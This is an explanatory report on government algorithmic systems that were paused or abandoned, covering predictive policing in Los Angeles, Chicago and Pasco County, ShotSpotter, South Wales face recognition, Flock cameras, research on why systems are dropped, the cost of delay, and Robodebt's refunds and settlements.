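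England already had a complete second set of exam grades. Arkansas could have gone back to the old home care hours, but many were out of date, and setting new ones required a nurse to visit each person at home. Idaho had to develop a new method before it could set new budgets.

The states also had a financial reason to resist. Restoring care hours costs a state money every week, while raising grades cost the British government little directly, because most of the burden fell on universities and later pupils. This may help explain why Arkansas officials fought the campaign against RUGs, as Johnson and colleagues describe.

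Timing also made it easier for A-level pupils to protest together than for care recipients. Hundreds of thousands of pupils received their results on the same morning, a few weeks before university courses began. Care recipients learned of their cuts one at a time, as they were reassessed, and many were too ill or isolated to campaign.

The delay also changed what a correction could achieve. A pupil who received a higher grade on 17 August could still use it that autumn, although perhaps not at the university of their choice. In Arkansas, a correction in 2019 could not provide the help that someone had gone without in 2016. At best the state could have paid compensation, but it would first have had to establish how much care each person should have received.

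## Police systems for forecasting crime, detecting gunshots and identifying people and vehicles

Police forces have dropped many crime-forecasting systems without paying much to anyone, because claims over them are hard to prove. Someone the police stop in the street seldom learns whether software sent the officers there, whereas a disabled person in Arkansas could see on paper that the state had cut their hours of care. To win damages over the software, the person has to show that the stop was unlawful and that a forecast led to it. The evidence is in police records, which may not mention the forecast. The officers may also have had their own reasons for the stop, and a court will usually judge it by those.

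### PredPol's daily maps

PredPol used machine learning to forecast where crime would happen. The Los Angeles police began using it in 2011 and later applied it to car theft and theft from cars. For each 12-hour shift, the software marked boxes about 150 metres wide on a map, and officers were supposed to spend time in them when not answering calls. The software used no information about individuals.

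The method came from earthquake research, where one tremor makes another nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the expected rate of crime in box n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μₙ is the box's background rate, and the sum adds an amount for each earlier crime in the box, at time tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how fast that effect fades. In an invented example, a box has a background rate of one crime every 50 days (μₙ = 0.02 per day), with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day. A car theft yesterday adds about 0.018, which nearly doubles the rate to 0.038. After a month, the added amount falls to 0.001. Even on the day after the theft, the chance of another crime in the box is under 4 per cent, so a box can rank near the top of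 the list and still have no crime on most days.

Mohler and his colleagues, who included the software's developers, tested the method in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the algorithm separately picked 20 boxes per shift, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. In separate accuracy tests in Los Angeles and Kent, England, 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime occurred in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes. Patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while the effect of the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant. Because the maps were assigned at random, this is fairly strong evidence of a modest benefit, although the 7.4 per cent was estimated from how crime varied with patrol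 time, not by directly comparing the two sets of days.

The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) was much more critical of the same company's product. Its journalists checked 23,631 predictions made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, and fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. They counted only boxes that the police had not patrolled, so patrols cannot have deterred the predicted crimes. The hit rate of less than half a per cent does not contradict the trial, because an analyst's boxes might have done even worse.

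Los Angeles police officers mostly made brief visits to the boxes, the small areas where PredPol forecast crime. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, in its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), counted 24,247 visits in January 2019. About 74 per cent lasted less than a minute, and the most-visited box contained a police building. The department's two systems for logging patrol time also differed widely. In one area, they recorded 3,877 and 901 hours for the same year. The inspector general declined to draw conclusions about crime from such data, and thought the short visits had probably had little effect on residents.

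The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, objected that the department's tools relied on data collected through racial profiling, according to Courthouse News. A follow-up to the randomised trial had found no significant difference in the proportion of arrests involving minorities between days when police used the algorithm's forecasts and days when they used the analysts'. The analysts used the same crime records as the algorithm, so this finding answers only part of the objection.

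In April 2020 the police chief, Michel Moore, ended the use of PredPol immediately. In a memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, he blamed the pandemic's effect on the city's budget, while the coalition credited its own campaign. The inspector general had reported a year earlier that the department was getting the software free, but Moore cited projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020), and the city had frozen new contracts. The department may have been about to start paying for a product whose value it had failed to measure.

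PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter and sells its own patrol-planning software, took on Geolitica's engineers and some of its patents.

### Points for people in Los Angeles

LASER, the other Los Angeles programme, targeted both places and people. Analysts mapped zones around clusters of gun crime and scored people with a fixed points formula. The original formula gave a person five points each for gang membership, parole or probation status, a past arrest with a handgun and a violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the previous two years added another point. The documents did not define that term, though staff said it meant a recorded contact involving a gun. Each police area was to list the 12 people with the most points as "chronic offenders" and send officers their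 photographs, addresses and car details. If officers stopped someone because of their score, recording the stop could raise that score further.

The inspector general found 637 people in the database, 112 of whom had no points. Some areas had ignored the formula and taken names from detectives or patrol officers. Of the 255 people with detailed scores, 44 per cent had one arrest or none for violent crime.

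The database held about 2,250 updates on these people, a third of which recorded arrests. For about half of the updates, the inspector general could not tell whether LASER had prompted the officers' action or someone had noted an unrelated event. He found only one complaint that clearly arose from a person's place on the list, and seven more that might have. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that few people objected, because four of the eight areas he visited never told people they were on the list.

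The results for places were no clearer. Violent crime fell by 5 per cent inside LASER zones in 2018 and by 4 per cent outside them. Just over half the police hours logged in the zones came from parked, empty cars, many of them at police stations inside a zone. An earlier evaluation had credited LASER with a fall in killings from 36 to 16 in the first area to use it. The research company that carried out that evaluation had also helped design the programme, and it received US$413,000 of the roughly US$900,000 in federal grants.

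The department told the inspector general that LASER was part of a toolkit that local commanders had adapted to their needs. The department suspended the list of people in August 2018 and stopped using the zones in April 2019. LASER's replacement, which the department calls data-informed, community-focused policing, still uses crime data to choose locations.

### Chicago's list of likely victims and offenders

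Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. The first version was a statistical model with two inputs. One was how many of a person's co-arrestees, the people arrested with them, later became homicide victims. The other was the same count for co-arrestees of co-arrestees. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list and left district commanders to decide what to do about them.

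Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this pilot for the research organisation RAND. The police refused to choose people at random, but they had left some people with high risk scores off the list. The researchers could therefore weight a comparison group to resemble the listed people in age, arrests, police contacts and risk score. After a year, people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. Homicides fell across the city, but the decline had begun before the list existed.

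The pilot tested police management as much as the model. Commanders got no practical guidance, and two-thirds of the presentations the researchers watched at management meetings never mentioned the list. A better forecast would not have helped much. As Saunders and her co-authors point out, even a "very high risk" person may have only a 1 per cent chance of being killed in a year, so the police would need to help a hundred such people to reach one future victim.

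The police expanded the programme anyway. By July 2018 it had scored 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor traffic offence, got a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrests did not. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One commander believed that about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the figure in the department's own data was 16.3 per cent.

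From March 2015 officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, which outside agencies could read. The county sheriff had been receiving scores under a 2015 agreement, and prosecutors and the mayor's office saw some too, although senior police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. A person who received a warning visit because of a score could face harsher charges at their next arrest, even if the arrests behind the score had never led to a conviction. Anyone trying to prove harm from a score would have to trace it through several agencies, none of which had monitored its use.

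The programme ended on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ended. It had cost US$3.8 million in grants, and the police had never obtained the model from the university that built it, so they could not have run it alone. The inspector general advised them to delete the scores from their databases, remove references to the scores from their orders and make sure that outside agencies could no longer see them. The police continued the warning visits, using names from other sources.

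### Pasco County's home visits

In Pasco County, Florida, it was much easier to prove that the list was connected to police action, because deputies told families about it on camera. The sheriff's office gave people points under fixed rules for being a suspect and for each arrest, including arrests that didn't lead to a conviction. People also scored higher if they appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months a computer produced a pool of names, from which analysts chose about 100 "prolific offenders".

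Deputies then visited their homes. The Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* found that the programme had covered almost 1,000 people in five years, at least a tenth of them under 18, and that deputies had made more than 12,500 checks. They visited one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times in about four months, although he already had a probation officer and his only charges were for taking motorised bicycles from carports. If families did not cooperate, deputies looked for long grass or missing house numbers and issued fines. A former corporal said his team was told to make people want to move and did not always log its visits. Most of the 21 families interviewed found the visits unhelpful or unbearable, though three parents did not object.

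The sheriff's office accused the newspaper of choosing its examples selectively and pointed to a fall in burglary and theft. Property crime had fallen about as much in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and violent crime rose only in Pasco.

Four people sued in March 2021, and the case settled in December 2024, just before trial. Their lawyers at the Institute for Justice published the terms in *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024). The sheriff admitted that the checks had gone beyond anyone's right to knock on a door, interfered with family relationships and violated due process. He promised never to revive the programme, and a federal court can enforce the agreement.

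A risk fund run by the state's sheriffs' association paid the US$105,000 settlement. The settlement covered only the four plaintiffs; divided among everyone the programme had targeted, it would come to roughly US$105 each. The intelligence section that ran the programme had an annual budget of US$2.8 million. In a statement carried by FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, the sheriff's office called the settlement "strictly a financial decision", since a trial could have cost millions. It also said that a court had found its written policies constitutional and that it would never apologise for keeping the community safe.

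In a favourable federal review, *An Assessment of the Pasco County Sheriff's Office's Focused Deterrence Strategy*, Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn (2022) examined newer, federally funded lists that excluded children and came with offers of social services, but left out the older programme. They found no sign that being listed led to more stops or arrests, though they relied on contacts that deputies had recorded.

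The sheriff's office also had to pay legal fees in a separate case. According to Southern Legal Counsel, which brought the case, a Florida appeal court ruled that the office had broken the law by refusing to release any programme records, even with private details removed.

### Dropped because of the work involved

Durham police in England used HART, a model trained on about 104,000 custody records, to sort people they had arrested by risk of reoffending. Those rated as moderate risk could join a rehabilitation scheme and avoid prosecution. The designers built the model to overestimate risk more often than underestimate it. When tested on later cases, it put about 63 per cent of people in the correct one of three risk categories. Civil liberties groups criticised its use of postcodes and commercial data about neighbourhoods, but the force said it dropped HART in 2020 because of the effort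 needed to keep refining the model and meet legal and ethical standards.

The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried PRECOBS, software that applied rules about burglary patterns to predict repeat break-ins near a recent one. An evaluation by the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg found that any effect on burglary was probably moderate and hard to separate from normal variation. The state gave up the software in 2019, after a sharp drop in burglary had left fewer series of break-ins to detect and less reason to pay for detecting them.

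### Paying for ShotSpotter while ending it

ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and lamp posts to locate loud bangs. Software trained on recordings classifies the sound, and the company's staff check it before alerting the police. Chicago signed a three-year contract worth US$33 million in 2018 and later extended it.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined all of the roughly 50,000 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers documented evidence of a gun crime in only about one response in ten. SoundThinking claims 97 per cent accuracy for ShotSpotter, counting an alert as correct unless a customer reports a mistake. Both figures could be accurate, because someone may fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, and officers who find nothing cannot know whether the sound was a gunshot or a firework.

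The system's effect on response times also depends on the type of call. The police superintendent and many city council members wanted to keep it because it could send officers to a wounded person when nobody had phoned. But about 97 alerts a day take up a lot of officers' time. Using the gradual rollout across police districts, the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares estimated that the system made police take about a minute longer to dispatch officers to ordinary emergency calls, and that officers arrived nearly two minutes later than they would have without it. In Kansas City, researchers led by Eric Piza found that the technology helped police collect more shell casings and similar evidence but did not reduce shootings.

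Mayor Brandon Johnson had promised to end Chicago's ShotSpotter contract. He announced the decision on 13 February 2024, three days before the contract expired, but wanted the service to continue through the summer, when shootings peak and the city was hosting the Democratic convention. That left him little room to bargain. The parties reached a deal within hours of the deadline, and the city agreed to pay about US$8.6 million for nine months, including a period for winding the service down. In September the council voted 33 to 14 to let the police keep ShotSpotter. Johnson said the council had no power to do so, and the service ended on 22 September. The city then asked companies to suggest other technology to detect gun violence, leaving open whether it wanted such a system.

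### Face recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police suspended live face recognition after losing in court and later brought it back. The system used a machine-learning model to compare the faces of people passing its cameras with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued after he came close to the cameras while shopping and again at a protest. The system deleted unmatched faces almost immediately, which protected people's privacy but also meant that hardly any of those scanned could have proved that they had been.

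In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. The force's rules left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. Bridges won a declaration but no damages. The force revised its policies and had the National Physical Laboratory test the software. The laboratory found no significant difference in accuracy between groups at the strict setting the police used, but more false matches for Black people at looser settings. The ruling had set conditions for live face recognition without banning it, and the force resumed using it after the tests.

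### Flock cameras and the problem of removing them

Flock Safety leases cameras that read number plates and record a vehicle's make and colour. Police can search their own cameras' records and, where the settings allow, those of other forces. This sharing makes the network valuable to investigators, but it is also the main reason cities have left it. A town that installs cameras to find stolen cars may later discover that someone elsewhere has searched its data for immigration enforcement.

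In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state said that Flock had given US border officials access to Illinois data in violation of state law. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, paused the company's trials with federal agencies and acknowledged that it had communicated poorly about them. The company says that its customers own their data and decide who can see it.

Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, switched off its cameras that month and gave notice to end its contract. Flock took down most of them, then put them back up without the city's permission. Evanston sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered the cameras, which Flock owned, while it waited for the company to remove them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already suspended its cameras when it discovered that Flock had installed two more without its knowledge. It ended the contract in December 2025.

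Santa Cruz, California, also voted to end its Flock contract in January 2026. In February, police in Mountain View turned off their cameras after finding that a nationwide search setting had let federal agencies query the city's data without the department's permission. Flock normally deletes images after 30 days, but cancelling a contract does not delete search results that other agencies have already copied into their own files. A driver whose movements are in those files would probably never find out, and would have trouble showing which city's camera had recorded them.

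## What stops a system already in use, and how long it takes

Governments often keep a system running for years after learning of a serious fault. Sweden's insurance agency used its risk model for seven years after an inspectorate found that it treated applicants unequally. England's exam formula, by contrast, lasted four days. Three groups of researchers have studied why organisations abandon systems, and their findings seem to conflict mainly because they collected different kinds of cases.

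### What lay behind 61 cancellations

Redden and colleagues asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports and government documents, mostly in 2020. Of the 61 paused or cancelled systems they found, 31 were already in use when they were stopped. Public bodies dropped another nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on face recognition.

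The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to contribute to each decision. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked figured in 31 of the 61 cases, criticism or protest by civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Nine of the 19 legal actions were bans passed by city councils. The researchers counted ten legal challenges, eight of them successful.

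Of the 31 systems in use, 17 ended after critical media coverage and 18 after a government review or legal challenge, so at least four had both. This suggests that private doubts are seldom enough to stop a system once it is running. It doesn't prove that press coverage makes a system more likely to be stopped, because the study has no comparison group of systems that stayed in use after similar coverage.

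### From discovery to shutdown

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 systems, of which 24 had been abandoned in at least one place and 16 were still in use. They built a timeline for each from news reports, court documents and social media, and identified six phases. People discover the system or the harm, diagnose the problem by gathering evidence, and disseminate what they find. A dialogue with the owner follows, then a decision. In the last phase, which the researchers call death, the owner winds the system down and the people affected seek redress. Phases can repeat, and some cases skip one or more.

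Pittsburgh police began a crime-forecasting pilot with Carnegie Mellon University in February 2017. The public could not object until October 2018, 20 months later, when it learned of the pilot from a paper the researchers published. Students then filed records requests, and in June 2020 they launched a petition that gathered 3,600 signatures. That month, 40 months after the pilot began, the city announced that it had ended. The city council banned predictive policing in September.

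Secrecy of this kind was one of the main causes of delay across the 40 cases. People whom an agency scores may not know the software exists, while people who use a product can see what it does. An American eating-disorder charity announced the end of its chatbot two days after an activist posted examples of its harmful advice. Missouri published its planned home care formula, so critics could work with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients before the state applied it.

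Systems also lasted longer when other procedures depended on them, as with the formulas for home care.

Publicity often sped up the decision to stop a system. Oregon's human services department ran a child-welfare screening pilot for four years, then halted it two weeks after an Associated Press story. But Jordan kept its algorithm for allocating cash aid after Human Rights Watch criticised it in a 2023 investigation that several large news organisations covered. The study may overstate the influence of publicity because the researchers picked cases with plenty of public documentation.

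### Why incident records and practitioners disagree

Chappidi and Singh started from 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies. A search for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" left 143. They removed 52 entries that did not involve an AI system or in which the owner had not given the system up. Of the remaining 91 systems, 77 (85 per cent) stopped after deployment.

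They also surveyed 28 people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. These practitioners described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that continued but, in their view, should have stopped. The table shows how many cases involved each type of cause. (The paper's text gives slightly different database counts for some of them.)

| Contributing cause | Incident database (91 cases) | Practitioners (17 cases) |
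|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Feedback or protest | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Law and regulation | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Trouble with data, models or testing | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Organisational problems | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Lack of money, skills or time | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

The two columns describe different kinds of failure. Systems enter the database because someone has reported harm or controversy, and journalists can see protests more easily than internal budget decisions. Practitioners know about those decisions, but most of their abandoned projects never reached the public. Only one of the 12, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, was deployed. Most likely, cost and bad data end many projects early, while public harm and legal trouble matter more after launch. This is tentative because only 17 cases come from practitioners.

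A single decision can also have both kinds of cause. When Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had accused of spreading misinformation, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining the model. The disputed end of PredPol in Los Angeles is another example.

### Endings that nobody counts

None of the three studies can show how often governments withdraw systems, because nobody knows how many they drop quietly or how many they use. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), a survey by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), gives some idea of what is missing. In it, 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using, were testing or had ended. They had ended 141 of these. Redden and colleagues had found only 11 cancelled systems in all of Europe outside the UK.

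The two counts are not directly comparable because the Dutch figure includes experiments from the previous five years, leaves out fixed-rule software and relies on the organisations' own reports. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many systems end without attracting attention. Only 22 of the 433 systems were in the government's public register of algorithms.

The United States publishes more, but its figures are hard to interpret. Federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About 9 per cent were retired (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The Department of Veterans Affairs alone retired 72, nearly a third of its list from the year before. But its definition of "retired", given in Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide,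 EHR-focused use cases* (2026), includes projects it stopped during development.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out that some agencies don't give their entries permanent identifiers. A renamed project can therefore look like one project ending and another starting. Even the previous year's total is uncertain. Government Executive puts it at 1,757, while the 69 per cent growth Brookings reports implies more than 2,100.

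### How long the main cases ran

This table shows the time from first use until the authority stopped or downgraded the system. Durations are approximate where only the year is known.

| System | First use | Stop | Time in use | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, exam grading | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | 4 days | Regulator gave way after protests |
| South Korea, AI textbooks | March 2025 | August 2025 | 5 months | Parliament changed the law |
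| Michigan, MiDAS fraud findings | October 2013 | August 2015 | 22 months | Agency head acted on staff complaints |
| Arkansas, RUGs | 2016 | 2019 | About 3 years | State replaced it after a court ruling |
| Durham, HART | 2016 | 2020 | About 4 years | Police found it too much work |
| Australia, Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | Government gave way during a test case |
| Netherlands, SyRI | 2014 | February 2020 | About 6 years | Court ruled against the legislation |
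| Chicago, Strategic Subject List | March 2013 | November 2019 | 6 years 8 months | Police ended it after funding ran out |
| Netherlands, childcare benefit model | 2013 | 2020 | About 7 years | Tax Administration stopped using it |
| Los Angeles, LASER | 2011 | April 2019 | About 8 years | Police ended it after criticism |
| Los Angeles, PredPol | 2011 | April 2020 | About 9 years | Police chief cited the budget |
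| Netherlands, student grant profile | 2012 | June 2023 | About 11 years | Agency suspended it after press reports |
| Sweden, parental benefit model | 2013 | Summer 2025 | About 12 years | Agency withdrew it during a regulator's inquiry |

Some dates are open to dispute. Redden and colleagues put the start of PredPol in 2009 and the end of LASER in 2018. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) puts the end of the Dutch childcare model in 2019.

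The systems that lasted longest ranked people or places for official attention, usually without telling anyone affected. A long delay can mean that nobody outside the authority knew of the fault, or that the authority knew and carried on. The Dutch student finance agency suspended its profile in the same month that journalists reported on it, so nearly all of its 11 years passed before there was much public pressure, and earlier disclosure would have helped students. In Australia, most of the delay came after the beginning of 2017, when the Royal Commission thought Robodebt's faults were already apparent, so claimants needed someone with the power to make the government stop.

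### What each month of delay costs

While a faulty system keeps running, its liability grows roughly as

L = n × e × c × T,

where n is the number of decisions a month, e the share that are wrong, c the average cost of putting one error right and T the number of months until the system stops. Suppose an agency sends out 10,000 debt notices a month, 20 per cent of them are wrong, and each wrong one leads to a refund of US$1,500. The liability grows by US$3 million a month. It reaches US$36 million after one year and US$144 million after four.

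The cost of each error also rises while the person waits for the money. If interest adds h a month, someone charged at the start waits T months, someone charged at the end hardly waits at all, and the average wait is T/2. Adding interest up to the day the system stops gives

L = n × e × T × (c + hT/2).

If h is US$10 a month, which is 8 per cent a year on US$1,500, interest comes to US$1.44 million after one year and US$23.04 million after four. Interest grows 16-fold when the delay is four times as long, and the total rises from about US$37 million to US$167 million.

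Under Robodebt, the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in invalid debts, an average of about A$34 million a month. Assuming it claimed them at an even rate, stopping at the beginning of 2017 would have prevented nearly A$1.2 billion of them. The refunds avoided would have been smaller, since many people had not paid their debts in full.

The formula fits some systems badly. England's exam boards issued all the A-level grades in one morning, so a slower reversal would not have produced more wrong grades, but it would have made each one harder to correct as university courses filled up. In crime forecasting, c is close to zero for the police because hardly anyone can prove a claim. PredPol therefore created little legal liability in its nine years of use, whatever harm it did, and the police had little financial reason to stop sooner.

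Switching a system off may not end its errors. Frimpong argues that old scores and categories can remain in an organisation's records and influence later decisions. He admits that there is no documented evidence of this in one of his two main examples, Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool.

### Who can make it stop

The people running a system can stop it fastest. Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems that Johnson and colleagues studied, and few explained why. An agency head can stop a system without a hearing or vote, but may have promised savings from it or defended it in public. The same official can usually restart the system as easily as stop it.

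Courts can overrule an unwilling government, but litigation is slow and expensive. The lawyers for Idaho's care recipients spent 2,000 hours and more than US$40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement. Johnson and colleagues found that every system ended by a court or an enforcement agency took much longer to stop than the others, often several years. This is partly because legal procedure is slow and partly because cases tend to reach judgment when the government refuses to give way. A government can act sooner when it expects to lose, as it did in Deanna Amato's test case against Robodebt.

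Legislatures can ban a whole type of system without proving that any particular system broke the law. Johnson and colleagues consider a clear ban much quicker than a lawsuit under older legislation, but Redden and colleagues note that campaigners had pressed for years before the votes on the city bans in their study. A law is also harder to undo than an official's decision, as with South Korea's new definition of a textbook.

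Auditors and inspectors can find faults but often cannot order anyone to fix them. Critical government reviews contributed to 12 of the 61 cancellations that Redden and colleagues found, and almost all of those 12 also had critical press coverage. Sweden's insurance agency kept using its model after the inspectorate criticized it. The data protection authority, which can enforce the law, then opened a case, and the agency stopped using the model within about two months.

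A vendor's decision to withdraw its product was a factor in only three of the 61 cases. In one, Clearview AI told Canada's privacy commissioners during their investigation that it would stop offering face recognition there. Such a withdrawal affects every customer in a country at once, though the company can keep selling elsewhere.

A government can also set a deadline for its own agencies. US federal agencies had until April 2026 to make certain "high-impact" AI uses meet minimum risk practices or stop using them. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that time, in some cases removing the high-impact label. According to Brookings, more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about how agencies were reducing the risks.

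## How the people harmed were repaid, and what it cost

An agency can refund money mostly from its own records, which show whom it charged and how much they paid. To compensate people for harm, it needs information it does not have, such as whether a debt notice made someone ill. Australia refunded most Robodebt payments within about a year of stopping the scheme, but individual claims for harm will take until 2028.

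### Australia's refunds and the first settlement

The government had collected about A$751 million in invalid debts from about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each. In May 2020 it announced that it would refund the money, which it put at A$721 million, nestegg reported. It paid most of the refunds late that year. The refunds were restitution, and people did not have to show that they had suffered to receive them.

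The first class action settlement, approved in 2021, added A$112 million for the time people had gone without their money. Services Australia's *Explaining class action settlement payments* (2022) sets out the method. The claimants' lawyers, Gordon Legal, received A$10.3 million, which left A$101.7 million. The agency worked out simple interest for each day between a person's repayment and their refund. That did not use up the fund, so it shared out the remainder in proportion to each person's interest. If I is one person's interest, T is everyone's interest added together and D is the A$101.7 million, then

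payment = I + (D − T) × I/T = D × I/T.

Each person's share of the fund therefore equalled their share of the total interest. A uniformly higher interest rate would not have changed anyone's payment as long as some money was left over. About half of the payments were between A$50 and A$300, more than a quarter were A$50 or less, and only 5.2 per cent were above A$1,000. They arrived in September 2022, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*.

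The Robodebt class action settlement paid nothing for distress or illness, and nothing to people who had never repaid any of their debt. The government did not admit liability, as LawFuel's *RoboDebt Class Action Settles At Court Door For $112 Million* (2020) noted.

### Why the court set it aside

The first class action had relied on negligence and unjust enrichment, the principle that nobody may keep money they had no right to take. The documents released by the Royal Commission supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. Claimants must show that an official caused damage by acting unlawfully while purporting to carry out public duties. They must also show that the official knew the act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both. The official's state of mind is hard to prove, but the claim allowed people to seek compensation for harm.

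In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal late against the 2021 settlement. They argued that no judge would have approved it with the new evidence. The parties reached a deal at mediation in July 2025, the month before a scheduled four-day hearing. No appeal court ruled on the appeal, though SBS describes it as successful. Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia set the old orders aside in June 2026 because both sides agreed. The government also agreed not to reclaim the A$112 million.

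### Who can claim under the second settlement

The second settlement provides A$475 million in compensation. Eligibility depends on what happened to the person's debt.

| The person's situation | Fixed payment | Proof of loss needed for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Debt based wholly on averaging, and the government collected some or all of it | A$1,750 | No |
| Debt later recalculated, and the government had collected too much | A$1,750 | No |
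| Debt later recalculated, and the government had not collected too much | A$1,000 | Yes |
| Debt based at least partly on averaging, and the government collected nothing | A$1,000 | Yes |
| Debt based on income details the person supplied | None | Cannot claim |
| Person close to someone whose death a Robodebt contributed to | None | Individual assessment only |

People who supplied payslips or other income details in reply to a Robodebt letter cannot claim if officials based the debt on those details. Five objectors complained about this, and one wrote that these people had "done nothing wrong". The judge considered the exclusion fair because the government had never raised an unlawful debt against them. That distinction is legally sound, but these people had also searched for old payslips because of the same letters.

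Claimants had to register by 6 March 2026, with late registration until 15 May. About 116,000 had registered by March, and SBS later reported about 125,000. The judge put the registration rate at roughly 34.4 per cent and did not treat it as a sign of support or dissatisfaction. The settlement was well publicised, but many of those affected struggle with official processes. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* warned that people who did nothing would receive no payment and would still be bound by the settlement. They have therefore lost the right to sue over Robodebt. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

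### A fixed sum or an individual assessment

The court set both fixed payments at the top of the ranges in the notice, which started at A$750 and A$350. A claimant who expects to be owed more can ask for an individual assessment instead. This can cover financial losses beyond the debt, up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed from a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Aggravated damages, for conduct that made the harm worse, have no cap.

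Gordon Legal, which also runs the scheme, decides whether each loss was more likely than not caused by the debt. A claim for illness needs supporting material from a doctor. One objector pointed out that people in severe hardship often could not get medical help at the time and so have no records. The judge expected the firm to take a sensible approach to missing documents. A claimant can ask for a second assessment within 60 days. If the approved claims exceed the money available, everyone with an individual assessment has their payment cut by the same percentage. Evidence before the court suggested they would still receive close to the full amount.

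### Administration, legal fees and the funder's share

The government pays up to A$60 million for administration on top of the compensation, or up to A$480 per registered claimant. The government had wanted firms to compete for this work. Barristers appointed by the court to test the arguments favoured a limited tender, but called it a "very close balance". The judge chose Gordon Legal without a tender because he doubted that one would save much, and thought a firm that had represented these claimants since 2019 would treat them with more care than one that relied on algorithms. The firm must report its costs every quarter. It also receives A$13.5 million in legal costs, about A$2 million less than a court-appointed expert considered reasonable.

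The fee for Omni Bridgeway, the company that financed the reopened case, comes out of the compensation. The company asked for 15 per cent, or A$71.25 million, arguing that nobody else would have backed the case and that the court should assess its risk as it stood at the start. The judge accepted that without the company, claimants would probably have received nothing more. But its contracts let it withdraw after the first stage, when it had committed only about A$2.3 million and taken on the risk of paying the government's costs. He awarded it A$35 million, roughly five times what it had spent on legal fees and insurance. The company is challenging the reduction, according to Caulfield (2026), *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

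After that fee and small payments to the lead claimants, about A$440 million remains, or roughly A$3,500 per registered claimant. The full 15 per cent would have left each claimant about A$290 less. People who choose a fixed payment would not notice the difference, but those with individual assessments might.

### Whether the money has arrived

On 21 October 2026, Services Australia said the first payments were still expected. Fixed payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* also said payments should start before the end of 2026.

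Many claimants still receive benefits, which a lump sum could have reduced. Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to stop the payments from counting as income for social security, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. Services Australia tells people they will not pay tax on the money, although the government planned to legislate that exemption later. Claimants must still report changes in their bank balances, so a large payment could affect benefits that depend on savings.

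### What the A$2.4 billion consists of

SBS puts the cost of Robodebt at A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the invalid debts and the two settlements. The first row of this table shows the A$1.763 billion claimed minus the A$751 million collected.

| Component | A$ million | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Debts never collected | About 1,012 | Claims the government gave up |
| Debts collected and refunded | 751 | Restitution |
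| First settlement | 112 | Interest, including 10.3 in legal costs |
| Second settlement fund | 475 | Compensation, including 35 for the funder |
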